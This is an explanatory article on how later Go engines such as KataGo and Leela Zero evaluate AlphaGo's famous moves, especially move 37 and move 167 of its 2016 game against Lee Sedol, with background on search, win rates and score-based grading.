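# What stronger Go engines say about AlphaGo's famous moves

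## Background: Go, AlphaGo and the engines that followed

AlphaGo was a computer program that played the board game Go. DeepMind, a London-based subsidiary of Google, developed it from about 2014 and retired it in 2017. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. In that match and in later games, it played several moves that expert commentators first thought were mistakes but later admired. The best known is move 37 of the second game against Lee.

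Programmers outside DeepMind have since written Go programs, or engines, that are almost certainly stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 and free to download. A hobbyist with a decent graphics card can set up the position before move 37 and use one to evaluate the alternatives. A judge engine is a later program used in this way to evaluate a move from an earlier game.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the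 opponent would have to fill both at once. The ko rule stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever.

The player with more of the board wins, and capturing stones is only a means to that end. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under the Chinese rules used in the Lee Sedol match in Seoul, players score one point for each board point they occupy or surround (the surrounded points are their territory). Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation called komi, which was 7.5 points in that match. The board has 361 points. If the players divide all of them, Black needs at least 185 to win, and with 184 Black loses by half a point. Professional games often end that close, so a move that loses a point or two can matter.

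Players count lines inwards from the edge, and most opening moves go on the third or fourth. A stone on the third line is low enough to secure the territory beneath it. A stone on the fourth line holds the edge more loosely but has more influence, meaning it helps its owner in later fights towards the centre. A row of stones has two empty points under each stone on the third line and three on the fourth.

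That sum explains the traditional view of the shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down. It is a common move against a third-line stone, giving the opponent some territory along the edge and the attacker influence outside. A shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone lands on the fifth line and lets the opponent crawl along underneath, gaining three points of territory per stone, which Go teachers considered too many.

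Move 37 was one of these high shoulder hits. Go players name a point by a letter for its column, skipping I, and a number for its row. Lee, as White, had just played Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo, as Black, answered at P10, one step towards the centre and one step down.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that training adjusts, with a search through possible continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) published the design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Its policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained this network to predict human experts' moves. The value network takes a position and returns a single number, an estimate of who will win.

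DeepMind trained the networks further through self-play, in which the program plays both sides of a very large number of games and the networks learn from the results. During a real game, the program runs a tree search. It follows sequences of moves from the current position, mostly those the policy network rates as likely, and uses the value network to evaluate the positions they lead to. It then averages these evaluations for each candidate move. The early versions also used rollouts, in which the program quickly played games to the end to see who won.

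Search makes the program much stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the effect in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their October 2017 paper on the AlphaGo Zero version. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it also used search. So search can overrule the policy network's first choice, and even a move to which the network gives a tiny probability can be the one the program plays.

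AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and gave no weight to the margin, which has misled many spectators. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Move 167 of the second game looked like a blunder to commentators, but An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, suggested that such a slack move might be better read as a declaration of victory. An engine that evaluates moves by points can mark such a move down even if it did not reduce the chance of winning.

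### The versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind used the name AlphaGo for several programs, and they differ enough that it matters which one played a given game.

AlphaGo Fan takes its name from Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (the highest rank is 9 dan). It beat him 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the referee, Manning, recalled having to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the company would explain the job. A University of Alberta page also lists informal games with less thinking time, which AlphaGo won by only 3–2.

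AlphaGo Lee played in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the program that played Fan Hui version 13 and the Seoul program version 18. The Seoul version had larger networks, and DeepMind trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program instead of games played by the policy network alone, as it had for the earlier version. AlphaGo Lee played move 37, and it lost the fourth game after Lee's equally famous move 78. DeepMind's only printed description of AlphaGo Lee is a brief one in the 2017 paper.

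AlphaGo Master appeared on Asian Go servers at the end of December 2016 under the account names Magister and Master, and won 60 games in a row against professionals, nearly all of them at a fast pace. Its 36th move, as White, against Tang Weixing drew wide praise. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and released 50 games it had played against itself.

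AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. It started from random play and used a single network for both policy and value, with no rollouts. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the gain to freedom from the limits of human knowledge.

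Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favoured variations that professionals had not known. But it was slow to master the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons. In December 2017 DeepMind generalised the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi under the name AlphaZero.

The ratings below come from DeepMind's own tournament, with five seconds per move.

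| Version | Date | Opponents and results | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to May 2017 | Professionals online, 60–0; Ke Jie, 3–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | AlphaGo Lee, 100–0; AlphaGo Master, 89–11 | 5,185 |

### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

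DeepMind published papers and game records but never released AlphaGo's program or trained networks. The closest it came to giving the public access was a teaching tool, released in December 2017, that showed AlphaGo Master's win rates for about 6,000 openings, with ten million search simulations behind each analysis. The tool covers only a fixed set of openings, and its analysis comes from a different version than AlphaGo Lee, which played move 37. Nobody outside DeepMind can run AlphaGo Lee on the position before that move to see how it ranked the alternatives.

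Outsiders could rebuild the method. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, within a week of the AlphaGo Zero paper. He had far less computing power than DeepMind, so volunteers ran the self-play games on their own computers and sent them to a central server, often with more than 500 machines connected. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, lists Leela Zero as a reimplementation of AlphaZero. The dates suggest it was based on AlphaGo Zero instead, since DeepMind did not post the AlphaZero paper until December 2017. The Leela Zero server closed in February 2021, and the project's website now directs visitors to other engines, including KataGo.

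Facebook's AI researchers instead used a great deal of hardware, training ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. They released the code and a trained network in May 2018. Their paper, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), reports a 20–0 record against top professionals. It also reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero paper left several important parameters ambiguous, so the Facebook team had to work out their role by experiment.

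David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, created KataGo and first released it in February 2019. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) aimed to reduce the computation required by the AlphaZero method. His main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the computation. Like its predecessors, KataGo started from random play and used no human games in that run, though Wu gave it some Go-specific inputs.

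One of Wu's changes matters especially for judging old moves. AlphaGo Zero learned only from who won each finished game, while KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu reasoned that a loss alone gives the network little indication of which area it misjudged, whereas a map of ownership shows where the error is. The change sped up learning, as he intended, and it also lets KataGo express how many points a move loses. Jane Street reported later in 2019 that this had made KataGo popular for reviewing games. Wu also varied the komi and some of the rules during training, which almost all earlier reproductions had kept fixed. Volunteers now supply the computing power for KataGo's training, and its developers were still issuing new releases in August 2026.

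*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) groups all three engines under the heading "zero learning". None of them is a copy of AlphaGo Lee, whose policy network was first trained on human games, so if one of them rates move 37 highly, it has not simply inherited that evaluation. But because all three learned by self-play and use the same general kind of search, they may also share weaknesses.

### Move 37 in March 2016

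The first expert reaction to move 37 was disbelief. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off, thinking someone had relayed the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay by a spectator, also records that he took it for a transmission error. Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his own defeat, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the 18 stones AlphaGo had already played. Lee took unusually long to reply. Redmond later called the move creative and unique.

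AlphaGo went on to win, which greatly helped the move's reputation. Google announced after the match that, based on DeepMind's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. The figure became part of the move's legend, but it measures only how rare the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78.

Not every expert treated move 37 as the turning point. An Younggil called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", but he also called Lee's answer exquisite and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. He reserved the word "brilliant" for moves 151, 157 and 159. Ten years later, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) still described move 37 as decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, arguing that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

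In 2016 there was no good way to settle such a disagreement. The professionals were weaker than the program whose move they were assessing, and the game's result was little evidence about a single move, since a player can win despite an error. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo changed that, because each can evaluate the position after P10 and after other moves. In December 2019 the game-review site AI Sensei published *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, which used KataGo to examine the move this way.

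## How an engine judges a past move and what it calls a mistake

To grade an old move, a reviewer loads the game record into an engine and goes to the position just before the move. The engine estimates how the game stands after the player's move and after the best alternative it can find. The grade is the difference between the two estimates, usually given as a single figure, such as a loss of 0.2 points or 3 per cent. That figure depends on the komi, the length of the search and, slightly, on chance. It also depends on the engine's standard for a good result, and AlphaGo's commentators did not always use the same standard as AlphaGo.

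### The first estimate

Before move 37 in Seoul, there are 36 stones on the board, it is Black's turn, and the komi is 7.5 points. Besides the positions of the stones, Wu gives KataGo's network the last five moves, the points that the ko rule forbids, the stones with only one, two or three liberties, the stones that a ladder would capture, the komi and some details of the rules. A reviewer should therefore load the whole game record instead of copying a diagram, and should check the komi, since a wrong setting shifts every estimate.

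One pass through the network produces the first estimates. The policy prior assigns a probability to each possible move, and the win rate is the estimated chance that the player to move will win. Leela Zero's network produces only these two. KataGo's also produces the score lead (the estimated final margin in points), a standard deviation for that margin, and the ownership map.

So far the engine has not read ahead, and doing so often changes its choice of move. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) checked this in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, using four versions of KataGo's network on the game that contains move 37. Depending on the version, the search settled on the network's first choice in 118 to 123 of the 212 positions, and led to a different move in the rest, more than two in five.

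### How the search spends its visits

A search consists of many visits. On each visit, the engine starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play, choosing moves for both sides, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the engine adds the result to the running average for each position along the line.

At each step the engine picks the move with the highest score under a formula called the PUCT rule (roughly, "predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees"). Wu's version amounts to:

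$$S_m = Q_m + k\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

- $S_m$ is the score of the candidate move $m$.
- $Q_m$ is the average value of all the positions the search has so far reached through that move, from the viewpoint of the player choosing it.
- $p_m$ is the move's policy prior.
- $n_m$ is the number of visits the move has received.
- $T$ is the number of visits that all the candidates in the position have received between them.
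- $k$ is a constant that sets the weight of the second part. Wu used 1.1.

The first part of the sum is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks when the search visits it and slowly grows again when the search visits other moves.

Real output makes the balance easier to see. A Go player once gave Leela Zero the same position three times, after move 50 of a game with Black to play, and let it search for three minutes each time. These are the figures for three of the candidate moves:

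| Run | Move | Policy prior | Visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M17 | 22.5% | 36,697 | 38.5% |
| 1 | K16 | 7.8% | 580 | 36.4% |
| 1 | J14 | 12.6% | 448 | 34.0% |
| 2 | M17 | 7.1% | 36,773 | 39.2% |
| 2 | J14 | 42.5% | 1,382 | 34.4% |
| 2 | K16 | 6.9% | 348 | 36.1% |
| 3 | M17 | 8.2% | 39,535 | 38.7% |
| 3 | J14 | 41.4% | 1,635 | 34.5% |

In the second run J14 had a prior six times as high as M17's, yet M17 received more than 26 times as many visits. Leela Zero measures value as a win rate between 0 and 1, and a constant of 0.8 in the formula fits its figures here. With that constant, M17 scores 0.392 plus a bonus of almost nothing, J14 scores 0.344 plus 0.048, and K16 scores 0.361 plus 0.031. All three totals are between 0.392 and 0.393. The engine always visits the move with the highest score, which lowers that score, so the totals stay nearly equal. A move with a poor win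 rate needs a large bonus to keep up, and its bonus is large only while it has few visits. Here a deficit of five percentage points kept J14 below 4 per cent of the visits, despite its prior.

A move's visit count therefore indicates how good the engine judges it to be, and AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by visit count alone. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also use the count to measure how reliable a win rate is, because a high win rate based on only a few visits is weak evidence that a move is good.

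The priors changed a good deal between runs, although the network and the position were the same. Leela Zero probably turns or mirrors the board at random before each pass through the network, and the network is imperfect, so its answer varies with the orientation. Leela Zero still chose M17 in all three searches. K16 had the second-highest win rate in the first two runs but was not among the five most-visited moves in the third.

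### Putting a neglected move on the board

A reviewer who wants to grade K16 can't rely much on the table from the first run. It puts K16's win rate 2.1 percentage points below M17's, but the engine gave M17 36,697 visits and K16 only 580, so it examined the replies to M17 far more deeply. In the third run, K16 is not on the list.

Unusual moves suffer most from this, because a low prior can keep a move out of the search for a very long time. In Wu's settings, a move without any visits starts with a provisional value up to 0.2 below that of the current position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the best of the other moves is worth about as much as the current position, the newcomer's bonus has to make up the 0.2 before it gets a first visit. That takes roughly 0.033 divided by the square of the prior. A move with a prior of 10 per cent needs three or four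 visits to the position, and a move with a prior of 1 per cent needs about 330. At 1 in 10,000, the figure Google DeepMind gives for move 37, the number is 3.3 million. (That figure describes human play, and AlphaGo used other constants, so the sum does not explain how AlphaGo found the move. A later engine may also give the same move a much higher prior.)

Wu noticed in informal tests that even after the search visited a good move, a bad initial evaluation could stop it from returning. This easily happens to a move that works only with an exact follow-up. During training he dealt with this by forcing a minimum number of visits, four or five in a search of 1,000 for a move with a prior of 1 per cent. He turned off forced visits for games that tested one network against another, because most of them go to bad moves and weaken play.

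The Norwegian chess grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer ran into this problem while reviewing a game with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine related to Leela Zero. He tried a move that the engine had not suggested, and the engine then rated it above its own first choice. When he took the move back, the engine returned to its old evaluation.

The reviewer can fix this by playing the move on the board and starting a new search from the resulting position, so that every visit goes to the replies to that move. Because it is now the opponent's turn, the reviewer must convert the result to the point of view of the player who made the move. The two estimates are comparable only if the reviewer also searches the engine's preferred move this way, with the same number of visits.

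Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, apply the same procedure to the pass, a move that engines almost never consider in the middle of a game. To find out what a turn is worth, they add a pass to the game record and have KataGo evaluate the position again. They can't just tell the engine that it is the other player's turn, because the network also takes in the preceding moves. The procedure doubles the number of evaluations, which is a real burden when a reviewer wants to grade every move of a game.

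Placing the old move on the board doesn't fully solve the problem. If a single surprising reply with a tiny prior refutes the move, the new search can miss that reply for the same reason the old search missed the move. A careful reviewer therefore places suspicious replies on the board too.

### Point loss, win-rate loss and noise

A move's grade is the difference between the results of the two searches. Point loss is the score lead after the engine's preferred move minus the score lead after the move played. If Black leads by 3.0 points after the preferred move and by 1.8 after the move played, the point loss is 1.2. Win-rate loss is calculated the same way from win rates.

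As a shortcut, many review programs compare the score lead before the move with the lead after it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call this difference the effect of the move. With a perfect evaluator, the effect could never be positive, because the estimate before the move would already assume the best play. Real engines sometimes show a player gaining points by moving, which means the earlier search undervalued the move. For moves as unexpected as AlphaGo's best-known ones, the full comparison is safer.

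*The Cost of Passing* puts the loss from a pass at about 12 points on the empty board, and generally between 10 and 13 in the early part of a game. A move that loses 0.2 points therefore keeps more than 98 per cent of the turn's value. No finished game can show a loss of 0.2 points. Under Chinese scoring each point of the board normally goes to one player or the other, so the final margin changes in steps of two. With a komi of 7.5, for example, Black can win by 1.5 or lose by 0.5, with nothing in between. A loss of 0.2 is an average, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of finishing one two-point step lower.

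Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that the win rate and score lead also fluctuate at random because of how the search works. In their earlier paper, they analysed the position at move 37 seven times at each of several visit counts. Early in the search, visits were distributed quite differently than they were later, and the longer the search ran, the further it moved from the policy prior. They settled on 100,000 visits for their other experiments.

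The next table uses invented numbers to show how the noise affects a small point loss. An engine prefers move A, the player chose move B, and the reviewer searches the position after each move five times, with the same number of visits each time.

| Search | Score lead after A (invented) | Score lead after B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| 4 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
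| 5 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Average | +1.2 | +1.0 |

On average B loses 0.2 points, but the estimates for each move differ by up to 0.5 from one search to another. A reviewer who searched each move only once might have found A ahead by 0.7 or B ahead by 0.3. The standard error of the difference is about 0.15 points, so even ten searches do not establish that the engine rates A higher. If the spread stayed the same, fifty searches of each move would reduce the error to about 0.05, enough to settle which move the engine rates higher. They would not settle which move is better, because a misjudgment that the network makes every time would affect all fifty searches.

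The Leela Zero runs show similar noise in win rates. Three runs gave M17 38.45, 39.23 and 38.66 per cent, a spread of almost 0.8 percentage points, even with more than 36,000 visits each. Reviewers have mostly guessed at how large a loss makes a move a mistake, using thresholds from less than 1 percentage point to 4, and the strictest of these is within the noise.

Repeating the search is a better guide to random noise than a formula that treats each visit as an independent trial, like a coin toss. Under that formula, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. But visits are not independent, because the engine chooses each one based on those before it, and they all use the same network. The formula gives J14 an uncertainty of nearly five percentage points after its 448 visits in the first run, while J14's win rate moved by only half a point across the three runs.

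### Why a win rate alone is a poor grade

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo report a win rate but no score. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) grades every move in 98,043 professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It uses KataGo because engines that give only a win rate grade moves badly.

One objection to judging moves by win rate is that it swings sharply when the game is close. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point mistake might reduce the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. The point is worth the same in both cases, but near the end the player has less of the game left in which to win it back. Ranking a player's moves by win-rate loss therefore tends to place small endgame slips above larger errors in the opening.

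In a lopsided game, the win rate has the opposite fault, because it hardly changes. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a game in which Black starts with a large handicap and loses a little of that lead on every turn. The win rate stays above 90 per cent for most of the game, then collapses when the lead disappears. Anyone reading only the win rate would look for something special about the last small mistake, although it was no different from dozens before it.

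The other objection is that engines of this kind were trained with a single komi, usually 7.5, while nearly half the games in Gao's collection used 6.5 and more than a fifth used 5.5. KataGo's win rate for Black was 56 per cent in the games with a komi of 5.5 and 39 per cent in those with 7.5. An engine that cannot change its komi would thus misjudge many older games before the first move. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, repeat both objections. The komi objection does not affect the Seoul match, which used 7.5.

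KataGo can handle other komi values because Wu varied komi during training, drawing it from a narrow range around 7 in most games and from a far wider range in one game in twenty. He also had KataGo play some handicap games and occasionally continue from a move that a full search might not have chosen. Wu wrote that these settings probably did little for the engine's strength. He included them mainly to train KataGo on positions where both players had made mistakes, which are rare in an engine's own games but common when reviewing human games.

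The score lead avoids the first objection because a lost point counts as one point at any stage of the game. Strong players already think in points, so they can check the figure against their own judgment. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that the score also carries much more information than the win or loss alone, which is a single bit.

But a score lead is an average, so it can favour the player who is more likely to lose. In another example with invented numbers, Black has a 70 per cent chance of losing by 2.5 points and a 30 per cent chance of capturing a large group and winning by 37.5. The score lead is then 9.5 points in Black's favour. The standard deviation that KataGo reports with the score gives some warning of such cases. Gao and colleagues, who include it in their dataset, found that the search makes this figure too large but that it still works as an indicator of uncertainty.

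KataGo's search also takes points into account, maximising the value of winning plus a smaller bonus for score. At the weight Wu used for most of his main training run, one extra point close to the expected score counts for about as much as two-thirds of a percentage point of win rate, or less when the outcome is very uncertain. The bonus flattens out for large margins, so gambling for a huge win gains little. AlphaGo had no such bonus, so KataGo can reject one of its moves for losing points even where both programs would favour the same player.

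The reliability of a published grade depends partly on the number of visits behind it. Gao used 100 visits per move and repeated the search with 1,000 only when a move seemed to change the win rate by more than 10 percentage points or the score by more than 5 points. That is reasonable for averages over tens of thousands of games, but when grading a single move with a low prior, a search of 100 visits may not visit that move even once.

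### Four meanings of "best move"

All of these grades assume that some move was best. In Go the word can mean at least four things:

- The move keeps a game-theoretic win, so that the player still wins if both sides play perfectly from then on.
- The move leads to the largest margin under perfect play.
- The move gives the highest chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.
- The move gives the highest chance of winning against the particular opponent at the board.

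An invented position shows how far these can come apart. Black has three moves to choose from:

| Move (invented) | Result with perfect play | Chance against an equal | Chance against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black wins by 1.5 | 97% | 97% |
| B | Black wins by 11.5 | 88% | 90% |
| C | Black loses by 0.5 | 45% | 99% |

Suppose a player has three possible moves, A, B and C. A and B both keep the win, but B wins by more, while A is the safest choice against an equally strong opponent. C sets a trap that this particular opponent always falls into. A commentator could call any of the three the best move or a mistake.

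With a fixed komi, the game-theoretic standard cannot distinguish A from B. A komi of 7.5 rules out draws (apart from rare repeating positions), so every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. All such moves rank equally, whether they lead to a win by 1.5 points or by 41.5. In a lost position, every move leaves the player lost, so no move can be a mistake by this standard.

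In the game with move 37, AlphaGo played Black with a komi of 7.5. Nobody knows who wins from the empty board at that komi with perfect play, but KataGo gives Black a 39 per cent chance of winning, which suggests that it may be White. If so, AlphaGo could not have made a game-theoretic mistake until Lee had made one.

Changing the komi restores the difference between A and B. If White received ten more points, A would lose and B would still win by 1.5. The margin under perfect play measures how far the komi could rise before the win disappeared, so finding the largest margin amounts to answering the win-or-lose question at every possible komi. KataGo's score lead is the closest estimate of this margin available to a reviewer. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen tested it by having KataGo play several games against itself. They used a whole-number komi that made the position even, and a person chose each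 move after long analysis. The games reliably ended in draws, which shows that the estimate is stable, but the test would not have revealed an error that KataGo made for both sides.

A win rate of 55 per cent means that players of roughly the engine's own strength would win from the position about 55 per cent of the time, given the mistakes they would go on to make. Weaker or stronger players would win at a different rate from the same position. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that if a network played perfectly, its win rates would tend towards 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Even near the end of a game, a win rate can favour the losing player. The commercial engine Zen 7 once gave White a 61 per cent chance of winning after a pass that had won the game for Black by half a point.

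Across the games in Gao's collection, KataGo's win rate for Black fell from 64 per cent with a komi of 4.5 to 39 per cent with a komi of 7.5. The professionals playing Black won 55 per cent of those games at the lower komi and 47 per cent at the higher. Three points of komi matter much less to human players because both will lose more than that through mistakes during the game.

Human players often judge a move by their chance of winning against a particular opponent, for example when they complicate a lost game or steer toward a kind of fight that the opponent dislikes. AlphaGo's search included no representation of Lee Sedol. A contributor to the forum discussion *O Meien on AlphaGo* explained that the program chooses its moves from the board position and assumes an opponent as strong as itself.

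### Move 167 of game 2

The commentators' verdict on move 167 is a good test of these distinctions. Late in the second game Lee, as White, played O19, on the top edge of the board, threatening AlphaGo's territory there. A human player would have been expected to defend, but AlphaGo played L11 in the centre. Lee answered in the centre, AlphaGo played there once more, and Lee then returned to the top with O17. Commentators thought AlphaGo had blundered and given him a fighting chance.

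Their complaint was about points, but AlphaGo may not have lost any. Points count the same anywhere on the board, and Kierulf (2016) thought that AlphaGo had simply secured points in the centre in exchange for those under threat at the top. He wrote this in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, published on the blog of his Go software SmartGo and written on the day of the game.

Even if L11 lost a few points, it was not a mistake by the game-theoretic standard as long as Black was winning both before and after it. The rest of the game is consistent with that. Lee resigned after move 211, and the British Go Association reported that the final score was a few points in Black's favour. But the result doesn't prove that Black was still winning after L11, because a player can blunder and still win if the opponent fails to punish it.

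AlphaGo judged a position by its chance of winning from there against an equal opponent. Professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, but Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had been confident since around the middle of the game. He added that its estimate was not always correct. Lee's impression agreed with the estimate, and American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as saying that he had never felt he was leading.

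That still leaves two explanations for a move that gives up points. AlphaGo may have accepted a smaller margin in return for fewer ways to lose, as in DeepMind's example of preferring a 99 per cent chance of a narrow win. Or its search may not have distinguished the move from more efficient ones. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain AlphaGo's slack moves in general the second way, arguing that the network does not favour efficient moves once the win is secure. When a dozen moves all have win rates close to 99 per cent, the differences between them can be smaller than the noise in the search, so the choice among them is close to arbitrary. In that case, giving up the points would not have made the win safer, and the commentators would have been right that a better move was available, though wrong that the error put the game in danger.

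A reviewer can use a judge engine to help tell these cases apart by searching the positions after L11 and after a defence at the top separately, and recording the loss in both points and win rate. A large loss in both would support the commentators. A large point loss with a clear gain in win rate would mean that L11 was the safer move. If L11 lost many points but the win rate hardly changed, indifference would be the likelier explanation. However, the judge's win rate assumes play at the judge's strength. A stronger engine may need a lead of only a point or two where AlphaGo Lee needed a larger one, so a move that wastes points by KataGo's standards could have been a sensible precaution for AlphaGo Lee.

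Gao avoided the difficulty by leaving such moves out of the players' averages. Once the leader's win rate stays above 90 per cent, or the lead stays above three points, Gao labels all the later moves "garbage moves". The rule makes sense for comparing professionals, and it would also avoid penalising AlphaGo for giving up points when it was safely ahead. It would not exclude move 37, which AlphaGo played with most of the board still empty and neither side close to a win, so a safe lead cannot explain any points that move lost.

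## What KataGo and Leela Zero say about move 37

The three published engine evaluations of move 37 all come from KataGo and date from December 2019, about 2025 and October 2026. They place the move, P10, among the best in the position but don't show that it was the single best, and nothing in them suggests that it decided the game. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of it by Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero, although reviewers have run Leela Zero on other moves from the match.

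### The position after White 36

In the game record, Lee plays move 36 at Q11 and AlphaGo plays move 37 at P10. Some web pages put move 37 on a different point. In the diagram, X is Black (AlphaGo), O is White (Lee) and the asterisk is move 37. The letters a, b and c mark three other moves that KataGo ranks highly.

```
   A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
19 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
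18 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
17 . . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . . . .
16 . . X . X . . . . . . . . X . X . . .
15 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . X . .
14 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . O O . .
13 . . O . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
12 . . . c a . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
11 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . O . . .
10 . . . O . . . . . . . . . . * . . . .
 9 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
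 8 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 7 . . O . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 6 . O X . . . . . . . . . . . . . O . .
 5 . O O X . . . . . . . . . . . X O . .
 4 . X X O O . b . . X . . X . X . O . .
 3 . X O X . O . . . . . . . X O O . . .
 2 . . . X . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

White has stones at both ends of the right side, at Q14 and R14 above and at R4, R5 and R6 below. With Q11 in between, most of that side looks like future White territory. Black's stones run along the bottom from Q5 to K4 and face a centre that is still empty.

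A shoulder hit this high usually draws the objection that it gives away territory along the edge, but Fan Hui thought this mattered less here. He wrote DeepMind's commentary on the match with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) announced the commentary that September, and *Learning to Play* quotes him at length on move 37. He thought White was already so strong on the right that a Black invasion there would not have been worth much, so Black lost little by helping White build territory. In return, the stone worked with Black's position along the bottom to create potential across the whole centre. He still thought Black should be reluctant to give away fourth-line territory.

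In the game, Lee, playing White, pushed up at P11 and never made the crawl underneath at Q10 that Go teachers warn about. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee moved out to N12, and AlphaGo then played G4 on the other side of the board. At move 63 AlphaGo took Q10, and Lee answered at R11.

The idea was also not entirely new. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that the user emeraldemon started on the day of the game, Robert Jasiek pointed out that the 9-dan professional Takemiya had pressed opponents down from the sixth line, one line higher than move 37 (P10), when building a large centre. Jasiek expected Takemiya to approve of AlphaGo's move.

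### KataGo's three verdicts

AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo in December 2019 and reported that KataGo would have made another exchange (a move and its reply) first and then played the same move, P10. So KataGo's first choice was a different point, but P10 was part of the same plan. A reviewer who checks only whether a move matches the engine's first choice would count P10 as a miss, although the disagreement is about the order of two moves. AI Sensei's short verdict omits the exchange's location, the network version and the number of visits.

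Wu gave a fuller assessment in an online discussion in about 2025. He has studied engine analysis extensively, though he describes himself as an expert amateur and not a master. According to Wu, modern engines' evaluation hardly changes when Black plays P10, or over the next two or three moves. He said that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other moves that were about equally good, so P10 was not a unique best move. He also said that a recent KataGo network gives P10 a policy prior of about 25 per cent. He did not say how many visits the evaluations used or how small the differences were.

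*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) compares P10 with E12, G4 and D12 (a, b and c in the diagram), the three other moves that KataGo ranked highest. The paper does not say whether KataGo ranked P10 above or below these three.

AlphaGo went on to play all three of them later in the same game:

| Move | What it does after White 36 | When AlphaGo played it |
|---|---|---|
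| P10 | Shoulder hit on the fourth-line stone at Q11 | Move 37; Lee answered at P11 |
| G4 | Shoulder hit on the third-line stone at F3 | Move 41; Lee answered at G3 |
| E12 | Presses on White's left side from the centre | Move 61; Lee answered at D11 |
| D12 | Shoulder hit on the third-line stone at C13 | Move 89, by then to connect Black's stones |

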